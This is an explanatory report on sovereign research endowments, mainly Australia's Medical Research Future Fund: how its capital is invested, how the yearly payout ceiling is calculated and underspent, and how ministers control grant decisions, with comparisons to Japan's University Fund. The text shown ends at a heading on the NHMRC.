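# Sovereign research endowments: Australia's Medical Research Future Fund, Japan's University Fund and the case for a public AI safety trust

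## What is a sovereign research endowment, and why would a government create one?

A sovereign research endowment is a pool of capital that a government sets aside and invests so that the returns pay for research. The capital stays in the fund, and the money paid out each year for laboratories, clinical trials or university salaries is called the disbursement. Private universities and charities have drawn on endowments for centuries, but most governments pay for research out of the annual budget, as they do for roads and schools. Australia and Japan, however, have each created a large research endowment.

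Australia's sovereign research endowment is the Medical Research Future Fund (MRFF), which parliament created in 2015 to support medical research and innovation. The Department of Finance lists A$20 billion of government contributions, the last in July 2020. The Future Fund Board, an independent body that invests several pools of Australian government money, manages the capital. The MRFF was worth A$25.4 billion at the end of March 2026, according to Capital Brief's *Future Fund delivers annual return of 11.7%* (2026), and has recently paid A$650 million a year in grants.

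Japan's University Fund started with ¥10 trillion (about US$63 billion at the March 2026 exchange rate), mostly from government loans. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public body that funds science, manages the money itself. JST's *FY2025 Annual Report* dates the fund from 2022 and puts its assets at ¥12.25 trillion in March 2026. The fund is meant to provide long-term income to a few universities that could compete with the best in the world. Its grants since 2024 total ¥78.7 billion.

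Both differ from an ordinary sovereign wealth fund, which a government builds to strengthen its own finances. Australia has one of those too, the Future Fund, which the government set up in 2006 to accumulate assets against the pensions it owes, according to the Australian Government's budget papers. By December 2025 it held A$267 billion and had never paid out anything for policy purposes, according to the Department of Finance's *Future Fund* page. The MRFF, less than a tenth of the size, had paid out A$3.8 billion. In *Net Debt and Investment Funds*, a paper for Australia's Parliamentary Budget Office, Gibson and Potticary (2019) likewise distinguish the Future Fund, which serves the government's long-term financial position, from the other funds, whose withdrawals go to specific programs.

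A donor who sets up a private foundation permanently gives the money to a separate legal body with its own trustees. A government that endows research instead keeps the assets on its own balance sheet, and a later parliament can change the rules or close the fund.

A fund can be called an endowment without having invested capital behind it. Australia's older medical research funder, the National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), pays its grants from the Medical Research Endowment Account, which gets its money from the government budget.

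### Three separate decisions

Somebody has to decide how to invest the fund's capital, how much to pay out each year, and who receives the money. One of these decisions can be independent of politicians while another is under their control.

In Australia, the Future Fund Board decides how to invest the money. Ministers give it a mandate with a target return and a view on risk, but the Act forbids them to use the mandate to steer money into a particular company or asset. The Board also sets a ceiling on spending each year, called the maximum annual distribution, and the government decides how much to spend beneath it. For 2025–26 the ceiling was A$1,055 million and the government planned to spend A$650 million. In the 2026 Budget, the health minister, Butler, announced in *Delivering world class health and medical research for Australia* that grants would rise to A$1 billion a year by 2030–31.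 The health minister decides what research to fund, and must take account of priorities that an expert Advisory Board draws up.

Japan divides the work differently. The government gives the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) a risk limit within which to invest, and a government meeting sets the total grants each year. To receive long-term money, a university must first win a special legal status, University for International Research Excellence.

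Calling either fund "independent" therefore leaves out most of what a researcher would want to know. Even the investing is less insulated from government than it looks. The Australian government recently rewrote the mandate of the Future Fund (the pension one), and the Treasury's *Future Fund's strong returns continue under modernised investment mandate* (2026) reports A$3.5 billion of new direct investments in "national priority areas" since then. The rise in returns that ministers cite, to 14.8% in the latest year, is weak evidence that this steering is harmless, since global shares rose by about a fifth in dollar terms in the year to March 2026, which would have lifted returns on almost any portfolio.

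### Three ways to pay for the same research

Australia's constitution lets the government spend only what a law appropriates. Parliament usually appropriates money one year at a time, through annual appropriations. The Department of Finance's *Guide to Appropriations (RMG 100)* distinguishes these from special appropriations, which give standing authority to spend under other Acts. One type is the special account, a ledger that reserves part of the government's general revenue for listed purposes. An endowment adds an investment portfolio to such an account.

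The Department of Finance and Department of the Treasury's *Statutory Review of the Medical Research Future Fund Act 2015* (2024) compares the three as ways to pay for the MRFF's grants. The table follows its analysis.

| | Endowment | Special account | Annual appropriation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty for researchers | Law plus a dedicated pool of capital, but returns vary from year to year | Law, but no dedicated capital | Least: depends on each year's vote |
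| Flexibility for government | Least, with extra administration | More, with little extra administration | Most |
| Raising grants with inflation | Limited by investment returns | Possible | Possible |
| Gross debt | Higher, because the government holds capital it could use to repay debt | Lower, if the government closes the fund and repays debt | Lower, on the same condition |
| Net financial worth | Rises with returns | Lower over time | Lower over time |

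In the table, "Possible" under indexation means only that no portfolio prevents it; a government can still freeze the grants. The last row assumes that investments earn more than the interest on the debt. A government that sells A$20 billion of shares to repay A$20 billion of bonds is not immediately poorer. It becomes poorer later only if the shares would have earned more than the interest it saved.

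Gross debt is what the government owes on its bonds. Net debt subtracts cash, loans and other debt-like assets, and net financial worth is all financial assets minus all liabilities. Borrowing to fill an endowment immediately raises gross debt but leaves net financial worth unchanged. The effect on net debt should depend on what the fund buys, because shares do not normally count as debt-like. Gibson and Potticary found that around 45% of the MRFF's underlying assets in June 2018 were shares, property and similar assets, yet the budget papers treated the whole fund as debt-like. Anyone who followed only net debt would therefore have missed much of the risk.

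Under the Department of Finance's *Investment Fund Principles*, the Budget is the primary means of allocating resources, and a proposed fund is tested on three questions: whether there is a clear need to reserve money outside the normal process, whether there is a clear need to hold financial assets when a special account might do, and who should manage those assets. The second test looks like the hardest to pass. A special account already gives researchers a legal promise of funding, so a government needs another reason to hold capital, and the obvious one is investment profit.

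### Borrowing to invest

A government in debt is in effect borrowing to invest when it puts money into an endowment, even money saved elsewhere in the budget, because it could have used that money to repay debt. Murphy and Brett's parliamentary briefing, *Medical Research Future Fund Bill 2015* (2015), quotes a commentator who made this complaint at the time, saying that a government in deficit had no spare money for the fund and would have to borrow more.

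Suppose a government borrows A$20 billion at an illustrative 4% and invests it in a fund that earns 5.3% a year, the MRFF's average annual return from 2015 to the end of 2025. The fund earns A$1,060 million a year and interest costs A$800 million, leaving a gain of A$260 million. If the fund then pays out A$650 million in grants, the gain covers A$260 million and taxpayers cover the other A$390 million, just as they would have through the budget. If returns drop to 3%, the government loses A$200 million before paying for any grants.

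Australia's Department of Finance and Department of the Treasury concluded in 2024 that the MRFF's returns had on average exceeded the government's cost of borrowing. But the fund earned only 0.2% in 2019–20 and 0.1% in 2021–22, while the government still owed interest on its debt. The government earned that margin by taking on risk, since shares return more than government bonds over time largely because they sometimes lose money. Firstlinks, an investment newsletter, describes Australia's A$10 billion housing fund as a leveraged position, with a fixed cost on one side and market returns on the other, and the same description fits a research endowment.

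Canada's government plans a similar C$25 billion fund for infrastructure. *The New Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Koplovich, Laurin and Busby, 2026) contrasts it with the funds of Alberta and Quebec, which invest oil, gas and hydroelectric revenue. The federal government will borrow the money for its fund, so the returns must at least cover the interest. Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer expects the fund to add C$25 billion to net borrowing and to raise interest costs accordingly.

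### Nominal and real capital

People often describe an endowment as perpetual. This can mean that it preserves its nominal value, so the number of dollars never falls, or that it preserves its real value, so the fund can keep buying the same amount of research.

At 3% annual inflation, prices rise by about 34% over ten years. A fund that stays at A$20 billion for that decade can then buy only what A$14.9 billion buys today, a loss of about a quarter of its buying power. To keep its buying power, it would have to grow to A$26.9 billion. If it stayed at A$20 billion for thirty years, it would lose nearly three-fifths of its buying power.

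Under the Parliament of Australia's *Medical Research Future Fund Bill 2015 Explanatory Memorandum* (2015), the Board must preserve the nominal value of the government's contributions over the long run, though that value may dip in a bad year. The Japan Science and Technology Agency, by contrast, will aim for a return of more than 3% plus inflation once it has built its full portfolio, and Japan's ¥300 billion cap on yearly grants is also set in real terms.

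The same distinction explains the entry "limited by investment returns" in the table. For its grants to keep up with prices indefinitely, a fund can pay out no more than its real return. If the MRFF kept earning 5.3% with inflation at 3%, its real return would be about 2.2%, or roughly A$565 million a year on the A$25.3 billion it held at the end of 2025. That is less than it now pays and well below the A$1 billion promised for 2030–31. Recent returns have been higher, at 8% to 9%, and if they last, the fund could sustain much larger grants. But a government can keep a promise made in nominal terms even as inflation reduces the amount of research the fund can pay for.

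### Research time and parliamentary time

The main argument for an endowment is that research takes longer than a parliament lasts. Australia's House of Representatives sits for at most three years. An evaluation that ran until 2023 looked at 167 clinical trials that the MRFF had funded between 2017 and 2021. Few had finished, and it was too early to judge whether they had changed medical practice. A researcher deciding whether to build a career on such work would like to know that the funding will continue after the minister leaves office. The preamble to the Act calls a perpetual fund "the most appropriate mechanism" for keeping money available.

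The capital guarantees less than it seems to, because a fund's returns move with the market, and so does any payout tied to them. In 2021–22 the Board's ceiling on payouts fell to A$455 million, well below what the government had told researchers to expect. The government made up the gap with A$172.5 million from the ordinary budget, and added another A$52 million the next year. The law still gives the MRFF some protection, since a government that wants to abolish it has to pass a bill through both houses, whereas it can let an annual program lapse by leaving it out of the next budget.

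The standard objection is that money held outside the budget escapes the yearly scrutiny that makes governments choose between competing uses. Tunny (2024), writing for the Centre for Independent Studies, an Australian think tank, argues that off-budget activity extends the reach of government, harms transparency and adds new risks to the public balance sheet. The cash balance that gets the most attention excludes investments bought for policy purposes, so a minister can announce a fund of many billions without appearing to spend anything. The Parliamentary Budget Office's *Alternative financing of government policies* (2023) warns that focusing on that balance alone may distort decisions.

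Defenders answer that little of this is secret. According to an assessment of Australia's funds published by the IFSWF, the international forum of sovereign wealth funds, legislation sets out how money enters and leaves them, and the annual Budget lists planned contributions and withdrawals. MRFF grants also count against the cash balance in the year the government pays them. This answers the concern about secrecy fairly well, but it doesn't give parliament a choice, because parliament can read about the withdrawals without having to vote for them each year. Ministers still approve MRFF spending each year through the Budget, which is odd for a fund meant to put research beyond the reach of short-term politics.

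## How does the Australian fund turn A$20 billion into a yearly payout?

The government put the A$20 billion into the MRFF in seven instalments between August 2015 and July 2020. The first A$1,010 million was uncommitted money from the Health and Hospitals Fund, an older investment fund that the government was closing. Most of the rest came from savings in health spending that the government had announced in the 2014–15 Budget. Ministers credited the value of those savings to the MRFF over the next five years.

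The fund received more than half its capital in the last two instalments, which the Department of Finance lists as A$7,831 million in July 2019 and A$3,212 million a year later. In June 2019 it held less than A$10 billion. About A$8 billion of the A$9.1 billion it had earned by the end of 2025 came after mid-2020. The small early grants are therefore a poor guide to what the full fund can pay.

### From the portfolio to the grant

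The money passes through two special accounts before it reaches grant recipients. The Future Fund Board makes cash from the portfolio available in the MRFF Special Account, which the Department of Finance runs. The health minister then asks the finance minister for a transfer to the MRFF Health Special Account, and the finance minister must order it. The health department uses this second account to pay universities, medical research institutes, companies and some government bodies. In practice, officials act for both ministers once a quarter, after working out which grant payments are due soon.

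The Act provides a separate account, the Federation Reform Fund, for paying state governments. According to the Department of Finance and Department of the Treasury, the health department has never used it, because of the extra administration. Two state governments did receive MRFF grants, but only because the federal government was then topping up the program from the ordinary budget, and that money was outside the health account and its restrictions.

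Each year's transfers must stay within both the Board's ceiling and the amount that the government approved in the Budget.

### The return that ministers ask for

Ministers issued the fund's investment mandate in November 2015, and it still applies. It sets a target for the average return of at least the cash rate plus 1.5 to 2.0 percentage points a year, after investment fees, over a rolling ten-year period. The cash rate is the short-term interest rate that Australia's central bank, the Reserve Bank, uses to steer the economy. The Board must also keep risk "acceptable but not excessive", using measures such as the chance of a loss in any one year.

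Ministers hoped the fund would have A$20 billion of capital by 2020 and make grants of around A$1 billion a year from about 2023–24, according to the Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* to the mandate. That payout would be 5% of the capital. The middle of the fund's target range is 1.75 percentage points above the cash rate, so a return at that level reaches 5% only when the cash rate is 3.25%. In September 2020, two months after the last instalment, the cash rate was 0.25%.

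The Board has beaten its target, with an average return of 5.3% to the end of 2025 against a benchmark of 3.5%. The fund beat the benchmark in six of its first ten financial years, matched it in one and missed it in three. Its best return was 10.9%, in 2020–21. Capital Brief reported a return of 8.7% for the year to March 2026.

But the benchmark is easy to meet when interest rates are low. In 2020–21 and 2021–22 it was 1.6%, below the Reserve Bank's 2–3% inflation target. A fund that earned 1.6% while prices rose at the target rate would have lost buying power even before paying any grants. Most of the other funds that the Board manages have to earn 2 to 3 percentage points more than inflation. The two departments called this inconsistent when they reviewed the Act in 2024.

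### How the Board works out the ceiling

The Board must send the finance minister its ceiling on the year's payout by the first Friday in November, about eight months before the financial year starts on 1 July. Besides preserving the nominal A$20 billion, it has to try to limit how much the ceiling changes from year to year. The Board describes these as "naturally competing objectives". For a given set of investments, keeping the fund's balance steadier makes the payout vary more.

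Its formula for the amount available for grants is:

Ceiling = A$20 billion × (cash rate + 1.75%) + 10% × (fund balance − A$20 billion) + discretionary adjustment

The first part, which the Board calls the target distribution amount, is what the original capital would earn in a year if the fund hit the middle of its benchmark range, whatever the fund actually earns. The 10% part, the amortisation amount, adds a tenth of any surplus over A$20 billion or subtracts a tenth of any shortfall. The discretionary adjustment lets the Board raise or lower the result for anything else it considers relevant, such as abnormal markets.

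In its published determinations, the Board works out the grants figure first, then adds an allowance for its own costs to reach the legal maximum. The 2024 review instead describes those costs as a deduction from the grants figure. The numbers that ministers and researchers argue about, such as A$1,055 million for 2025–26, are for grants alone.

Releasing a tenth of the surplus each year would take much longer than ten years to use it up, because the Board recalculates the surplus every year and the surplus earns a return in the meantime. If the fund earns exactly its benchmark and the government spends the full ceiling, the surplus shrinks each year by 10% minus the rate of return, so it would not shrink if returns stayed above 10%. At a return of 5.85%, it shrinks by 4.15% a year, and about two-thirds of it remains after a decade.

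Two determinations show that the formula can produce quite different results. The figures in the table come from the Future Fund's *Maximum annual distribution for financial year 2021-22* (2020) and *Maximum annual distribution for financial year 2024-25* (2023).

| A$ million unless marked | 2021–22 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash rate on the calculation date | 0.25% | 4.1% |
| Middle of the benchmark range | 2.0% | 5.85% |
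| Target distribution amount | 400 | 1,170 |
| Surplus over A$20 billion | 553 | 1,967 |
| One-tenth of the surplus | 55 | 197 |
| Discretionary adjustment | 0 | −394 |
| **Ceiling for grants** | **455** | **973** |
| Allowance for costs | 94 | 168 |
| Legal maximum including costs | 549 | 1,141 |

The ceiling on the fund's payout fell from A$579 million in 2020–21 to A$455 million in 2021–22, mainly because the Reserve Bank had cut the cash rate to 0.25%. That left a target distribution of just A$400 million on A$20 billion of capital. The Board set that year's ceiling in October 2020, early in what turned out to be the fund's best year. The government had planned to spend A$627.5 million, so a top-up of A$172.5 million covered the difference.

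The formula has a weakness because the payout ceiling follows a short-term interest rate, while the fund's ability to pay depends on shares, property and other assets that often move differently. The 2024 review acknowledges this mismatch.

By September 2023 the cash rate had risen to 4.1%, and the target distribution alone came to A$1,170 million. Adding a tenth of the surplus brought the total to A$1,367 million, 57% more than the previous year's ceiling of A$870 million. The Board then subtracted A$394 million, twice the A$197 million it had added for the surplus, so the ceiling rose by only 12%. In effect, it treated a fund with a surplus of nearly A$2 billion as if it had a shortfall of the same size. It briefly cited an uncertain market outlook, the sharp rise in the target distribution over twelve months, the size of recent ceilings, and its duties to preserve the capital and smooth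 the payout.

Smoothing is a sound reason for a cut in a single year, since a jump of 57% could easily have reversed, but the Board seems to have kept making cuts. On 30 September 2024 the cash rate was 4.35% and the fund held A$23.3 billion, so the same method would have given about A$1,550 million for 2025–26 before any adjustment. The Board allowed A$1,055 million. For 2026–27 the method again gives about A$1,550 million, and the Board allowed A$1,100 million. If the Board kept the same formula and calculation date, it cut roughly A$490 million and then A$450 million.

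### Why spending fell behind the ceiling

Until 2018–19 the health department waited for the Board's figure each November, sought approval through the Budget, and then had twelve months to design a grant round, choose the recipients and sign the contracts. Applicants and officials both found this rushed. The government responded with the 10-year Plan, which sets out in advance how much the MRFF will pay each year. The third and current version allocates A$650 million a year from 2024–25 to 2033–34 across 22 initiatives. The Plan has no legal force, and its totals are only loosely related to the ceiling.

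The difference hardly showed at first, and in the two years of budget top-ups the ceiling was actually too low for the Plan.

| Financial year | Ceiling (A$m) | Drawn from the MRFF (A$m) | Top-up from the budget (A$m) | Ceiling left unused (A$m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 243 | 205 | – | 38 |
| 2019–20 | 396 | 393 | – | 3 |
| 2020–21 | 579 | 573 | – | 6 |
| 2021–22 | 455 | 455 | 172.5 | 0 |
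| 2022–23 | 598 | 598 | 52 | 0 |
| 2023–24 | 870 | 650 | – | 220 |
| 2024–25 | 973 | 650 | – | 323 |
| 2025–26 | 1,055 | 650 (planned) | – | 405 |

The government left A$948 million of permitted spending unused over the last three years in the table. Medical research institutes complained publicly when it published the third Plan in May 2024 without raising the total (Research Professional News, *Medical institutes disappointed as Australian fund's 10-year plan retains A$650 million*).

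The Times Higher Education's *Australian medical research being ‘short-changed’* (2026) goes too far in describing the government as overriding the Board's advice, because the Board limits what ministers may draw and offers no view on what they ought to draw. Permission to spend any unused money lapses at the end of the year, but the money stays invested, and a tenth of it counts towards the next ceiling. Researchers wait longer for the money, and lose it altogether only if later governments never raise the payout.

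### What the fund could afford

Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, asked for an official estimate of how much more the fund could pay. In response, the Parliamentary Budget Office's *Alternative MRFF disbursements allocated to the ten year medical research plan* (2025) projects the fund's balance under several levels of grants, starting from an estimated A$24.1 billion in June 2025. The last column below restates the results in 2024–25 prices, assuming inflation of 2.5% a year, the middle of the Reserve Bank's target range.

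| Yearly grants | Balance in 2035–36 | Same balance in 2024–25 prices |
|---|---|---|
| A$650 million | A$35.4 billion | A$27.0 billion |
| A$750 million | A$33.9 billion | A$25.8 billion |
| A$1 billion | A$30.1 billion | A$23.0 billion |
| A$1.4 billion | A$24.1 billion | A$18.4 billion |

Critics of the government focused on the last row. *Australia can double medical research funding* (Ryan, 2025) argued that the government could more than double the grants and still hold more in the fund than anyone had intended. That is correct in nominal dollars, and the Act requires the Board to preserve the fund's nominal value. But a balance that stays at A$24.1 billion for eleven years loses nearly a quarter of its buying power. With payouts of A$650 million a year, the capital instead grows by about 12% after inflation over that period, so the government has been building up the fund as well as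 preserving it.

A flat payout of about A$900 million would roughly preserve the capital's buying power on these assumptions. That is well above the A$565 million the fund could pay at its average past return with 3% inflation, partly because only the A$565 million would rise with prices each year. The costing also assumes higher returns than the fund has averaged. Its figures imply returns of about 5.7% before fees in 2025–26 and 6.7% by 2035–36. At the 5.3% after fees that the fund has averaged since 2015, the payout that keeps the nominal balance steady drops from A$1.4 billion to about A$1.3 billion. The Parliamentary Budget Office calls its projections highly uncertain.

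### The argument over A$650 million

The government defends the fixed A$650 million payout mainly on the grounds of stability, arguing that it lets researchers plan regardless of how markets perform. Simpson (2026), an official who replied to the Australian Society for Medical Research on the health minister's behalf, pointed out that the ceiling had varied a great deal and had twice fallen short of what the Plan promised. Simpson added that the government also spends around A$1 billion a year through the NHMRC.

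Stability is a good reason for a payout that doesn't follow the ceiling up and down, but a much weaker reason for this particular amount. A steady A$870 million would have fitted under every ceiling from 2023–24 to 2026–27, though nobody could have known that in 2023. Another shortfall is also less likely now because the surplus is so much bigger. If the cash rate fell back to 0.25% while the fund held the A$25.4 billion it had in March 2026, the target distribution would again be A$400 million, but a tenth of the surplus would add A$540 million, for a ceiling of A$940 million before any discretionary cut. Even if the fund lost a tenth of its value at the same time, the formula would still give about A$690 million.

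Butler, the health minister, gave parliament a different reason in November 2025, saying that MRFF applicants already succeed more often than applicants to other schemes. About 21% of them succeed, according to Times Higher Education, compared with 12.1% in the NHMRC's competitive schemes in 2025. This shows that the NHMRC is short of money, which is not a good reason to leave MRFF money unspent. Butler also said the government might reconsider the amount once it had a national strategy for health and medical research.

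Shane Huntington, who runs the Australian Society for Medical Research, suspects a simpler motive for the low payouts, which is that they spare ministers the embarrassment of cutting grants after a bad year and the unspent money makes the budget look healthier. Huntington is inferring the motive, but the incentive exists, because every extra A$100 million in grants worsens that year's cash balance. Huntington also complains that inflation erodes the payout. If inflation averages 2.5%, A$650 million will buy a fifth less research in the last year of the current Plan than in the first.

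### Attempts to change the rule

Governments from both sides of Australian politics have tried to hold the fund's yearly payout at A$650 million. In 2021 the Liberal–National government proposed a bill to cap it at that amount. Tim Ayres, then an opposition senator, called the cap "yet another broken promise" and said the fund could pay A$1 billion. The bill lapsed after the 2022 election, which Ayres's party won, but the new government kept the payout at A$650 million.

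The 2024 review went further than the bill and recommended abolishing the Board's ceiling. The Act would instead set a fixed yearly sum, perhaps A$650 million at first. After consulting the Board, the Treasurer and the finance minister could change the sum through a legal instrument that parliament could strike down, and they might have to review it at least every five years. Australia already runs other funds this way. The Future Drought Fund pays A$100 million a year and the Disaster Ready Fund A$200 million. The Housing Australia Future Fund pays A$500 million, which will start to rise with inflation in 2029–30.

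The two departments expected a fixed sum to give officials more time to design grants. They also thought it could raise returns, because the Board would no longer have to consider preserving the nominal A$20 billion when setting a yearly ceiling. The Board could then put more of the money into long-term investments that earn more on average, and ministers could ask for a higher benchmark.

Researchers would also gain something from the proposal. A government can now underspend simply by asking for less than the ceiling, but if the sum were fixed in law, it would have to change the instrument publicly to do so. The drawback is that nobody outside government could stop ministers from spending too much, because they would only have to hear the Board's opinion instead of being bound by its ceiling. A government that needed money for research before an election could raise the payout and leave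 its successors with a smaller fund.

Parliament had not adopted the proposal fifteen months later. In March 2026 Simpson still described the Board's yearly determination as a requirement of the Act.

### The 2026 Budget

In May 2026 the government agreed to increase the amount but left the ceiling unchanged. According to the Department of Health's *Strategy and funding for a thriving health and medical research sector*, the MRFF will receive A$508.5 million over four years, on the way to the A$1 billion a year promised for 2030–31. Ministers had hoped to reach that figure about seven years earlier. If inflation averages 2.5% until 2030–31, the A$1 billion will buy what about A$880 million bought in 2025–26.

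Ryan (2026), in *A Win for Medical Research and for Australians' Health*, called the increase a significant win, though less than the fund could release. The money was not available immediately. According to Hawker Britton's *2026-27 Federal Budget* (2026), the government placed it in the Contingency Reserve, a part of the Budget for spending not yet assigned to programs, until it finished the national strategy.

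It is also unclear how quickly the payout will rise. The institutes' association reads the budget papers as showing about A$745 million by 2029–30, according to The Point's *Medical research funding boost hailed as a really big win* (2026), which would leave A$255 million of the increase to arrive in a single year. That reading is also hard to reconcile with the headline figure of A$508.5 million extra over four years. Research Australia's *Health and medical research and innovation gets budget lift* dates the four years from 2026–27, so they end in 2029–30. If payouts climb steadily to A$745 million by then, the extra money can total at most A$95 million a year, or A$380 million. The figures would fit if the A$508.5 million also included the A$350 million rise due in 2030–31, but that would leave only about A$160 million for all the years before it. Institutes that are short of money now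 would then have to wait until the end of the decade for most of the promised increase.

A payout of A$1 billion also leaves less room under the ceiling. With the fund at its March 2026 balance and no discretionary cut, the formula allows A$1 billion as long as the cash rate stays above about 0.55%. If the Board keeps cutting the ceiling by A$450 million a year, the cash rate has to stay above 2.8%. Below that, the government would have to break its promise or, as it did in 2021–22, top up the grants from the ordinary budget.

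## Who decides which research the Australian fund pays for?

The health minister has more influence than anyone else over what the MRFF's yearly payout funds. An expert board first sets broad priorities. The minister then chooses the topics and can decide not to hold a competition. Committees score most applications near the end of the process.

### The legal chain

Under the current *Medical Research Future Fund Act 2015* (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, 2015), the Australian Medical Research Advisory Board's two main jobs are to set a five-year Strategy (section 32D) and a list of two-year Priorities consistent with it (section 32E). When setting the Priorities, the Board must consider the burden of disease, the practical benefit to as many Australians as possible, value for money, and how the fund's grants complement other research funding. Parliament cannot veto either document, and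 the Board cannot amend either once it is in force. The Strategy cannot require a grant to a particular person or project. Murphy and Brett noticed that this ban does not cover the Priorities, and found no official explanation for the difference.

Section 15A lets the health minister order the finance minister to release money, and section 32A summarises this arrangement. The health minister must take the Priorities into account, "has the power to seek expert advice" on the merits of a grant, and may consider anything else relevant. These sections do not require the minister to seek advice, follow the Priorities, or even consider the Strategy.

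The Australian National Audit Office examined how these funding decisions were made in practice up to mid-2021. The central step is the grant opportunity, which is either a call for applications or an invitation to a single applicant. Each grant opportunity has its own budget and rules.

| Step | Who decides | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and Priorities | Advisory Board | Must consult researchers and consumers |
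| Programs and their budgets | Cabinet, through the Budget | The ceiling on payouts |
| Grant opportunity | Health minister, on the department's advice | The Priorities and general government grant rules |
| Scores for applications | A committee of assessors | Published criteria |
| Individual grants | Senior health officials | The committee's scores and the money available |
| Announcement | Health minister | Deadlines for publishing details |

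Officials approve individual grants only because the minister has delegated that power to them, and section 61A requires them to follow any directions the minister gives. A minister could therefore decide grants personally without changing the law, although the general grant rules would require written advice on the merits before the decision and a written record of the reasons after it. By mid-2021 a minister had personally approved grants only once, and had accepted an independent expert panel's list.

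The minister also controls who sits on the Advisory Board. The chief executive of the NHMRC has a permanent seat. The minister appoints up to seven other people for terms of up to five years and can dismiss them at will. Together the members must cover eight fields, from medical research to philanthropy, but the minister judges whether they do. The Board had its full eight members in August 2026, according to the Australian Medical Research Advisory Board's *Medical Research Future Fund Strategy and Priorities* (2026). For part of 2021, its only member was the NHMRC's chief executive.

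### What "take into account" requires

In Australian law, a duty to take something into account is only a duty to consider it. The leading case is the High Court's 1986 decision in *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend*. If a minister ignores a matter that an Act requires them to consider, a court can set the decision aside. But the minister normally decides how much weight the matter deserves, and a court will interfere with that judgement only if the result is plainly unreasonable. A health minister who seriously considers the Priorities and then funds something else has probably obeyed section 15A.

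The Priorities are also so broad that a minister would struggle to depart from them. The Australian Medical Research Advisory Board's *Consultation Guide* (2026) lists the 12 that applied from 2024 to 2026, including preventive and public health research, translation and commercialisation, and "priority populations". It is hard to think of a medical project that fits none of them. In the May 2026 Budget the government promised A$210 million for national research priorities, including new cancer and genomics programs. Neither field appears by name in the 12 Priorities, but both programs fit easily under translation.

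The Board has proposed fewer and more specific Priorities to replace the set that expired on 6 November 2026. More specific Priorities would make it easier to see when a minister had departed from them, though ministers would still be free to do so.

The duty also applies late in the process. Section 15A covers the quarterly requests for money, and by then the minister has chosen the topic and officials have usually chosen the grant recipients. The department can fix this by telling the minister which Priorities a grant opportunity addresses before the minister approves it, but it did so inconsistently until 2021.

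### Topic, method and timing

Cabinet decides a lot through the Budget and the 10-year Plan, but the Plan's initiatives are broad and leave many choices open. For the research missions, which are large programs on problems such as brain cancer and mental health, expert panels appointed by the minister have written roadmaps to guide these choices. For other initiatives, health officials look for gaps in existing research and for neglected needs, such as those of rural patients, and may then offer the minister several options.

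The minister's second choice is whether to hold a competition. Government grant rules favour open, merit-based selection, but a minister or official can agree to another method, and officials should then record why. A program in the 2026 Budget uses both methods. It provides A$127.6 million to turn promising research into treatments, and the Australian Medical Research Advisory Board says that "going forward" projects will be selected competitively. The government had already named the first two recipients, the Australian Epilepsy Project (A$30 million) and the Australian Centre for Accelerating Diabetes Innovation (A$14.6 million). Together they receive 35% of the money. The phrase "going forward" implies that rivals could not bid for that share, though both recipients may well deserve it.

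Finally, after an official approves a list of winners, the department tells the minister, who announces them. The department must publish details of a grant within 21 days of the agreement taking effect, and section 58 requires the minister to publish the amount and the recipient soon after payment. The minister therefore has some choice over when to announce a grant, but cannot keep it secret for long.

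### Types of grant and who runs the rounds

The health department sorts its grants into three types:

- **Competitive:** the department advertises the opportunity, and independent assessors score the applications against published criteria.
- **Competitive pre-qualified:** the money goes to an organisation that has already won a competition outside the MRFF, such as the NHMRC's selection of research translation centres.
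- **Targeted:** the department invites one applicant and assesses its proposal against set criteria. This is a non-competitive grant.

The labels can be misleading, because the NHMRC also advertises "targeted competitive" rounds, in which several institutions compete but only those on its approved list may apply. The Australian National Audit Office examined the guidelines for 46 grant opportunities. Six were for open competitions, 26 for restricted or targeted competitions, and 12 for one-off or non-competitive grants. The other two drew on the NHMRC's fellowship scheme.

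The health department pays other agencies to run most rounds. The NHMRC handled 30 of the 46 rounds, and the Business Grants Hub, a unit of the industry department, handled 15. Cancer Australia, a government agency that stopped running rounds in 2018, handled one. These agencies advertise the opportunity, set up the assessment committee and prepare the contracts. Committee members must declare conflicts of interest and do not see the applications affected. The agency then sends the health department a list of applications good enough to fund, and an official approves as many as the budget allows.

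### The choice parliament made in 2015

When the government announced the fund in 2014, it said the money would go mainly to the NHMRC. The bill it introduced in May 2015 contained no such commitment and no process for choosing grants. King, then the Labor opposition's health spokesperson, warned that ministers could spend the money on election projects "with no independent, peer reviewed oversight". Giles, another Labor member, told the House that the bill allowed ministers to delegate funding decisions but did not require it, which left a risk that grants would be awarded regardless of merit.

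Labor tried to have the chief executive of the NHMRC decide which research to fund, but lost the vote. In June the government passed 22 amendments of its own, which created the Advisory Board, the Strategy and the Priorities, and required the minister to take the Priorities into account. Labor called these changes "second-class" but did not oppose them.

A Senate committee then invited comments on the amended bill. Murphy and Brett list seven submissions in favour of expert or peer review of grants. The Victorian government wanted independent, peer-reviewed advice to be the only basis for funding. The MRFF Action Group, a research-sector alliance, wanted the minister to be required to obtain and consider expert advice, but the Act as passed only allows the minister to seek it. In Hospital + Healthcare's *Making a fuss over medical research*, Phoebe Phillips, the president of the Australian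 Society for Medical Research, called for compulsory peer review so that money would not simply go to the "loudest speaker".

The committee preferred to keep the new fund separate from the NHMRC. The Parliament of Australia's *Key Issues*, a chapter of the committee's report, cites witnesses who said that the NHMRC's law stopped it from paying for clinical infrastructure, and that the NHMRC could not adequately support an invention on its way to market. Such limits are a good reason to have a second program, but they do little to justify putting a minister in charge of it, because parliament could have widened the NHMRC's powers or given the new board the final say.

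The Greens, a smaller party, negotiated further changes in August. BiotechDispatch's *AusBiotech welcomes parliamentary approval of MRFF* lists the main ones:

- The Advisory Board must consult before it sets the Strategy and Priorities.
- Its members must include people with expertise in philanthropy and consumer issues.
- The government must publish its funding decisions.
- A review in 2023 must check whether the fund has offset cuts to other medical research funding.
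- The definition of medical innovation covers more than treatments.

The Senate passed 20 amendments. According to King, the government then had to vote down one of its own because parliamentary clerks had ruled it unconstitutional. Both houses agreed on the final text on 13 August.

Cormann and Ley (2015), then the finance and health ministers, announced in *Medical Research Future Fund Bill passes* that an independent expert board would administer the fund. This overstated the Board's role, which is to advise the minister on spending priorities, according to the Australian Department of Health's *Australian Medical Research Advisory Board (AMRAB)*.

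### The NHMRC and the Australian Research Council

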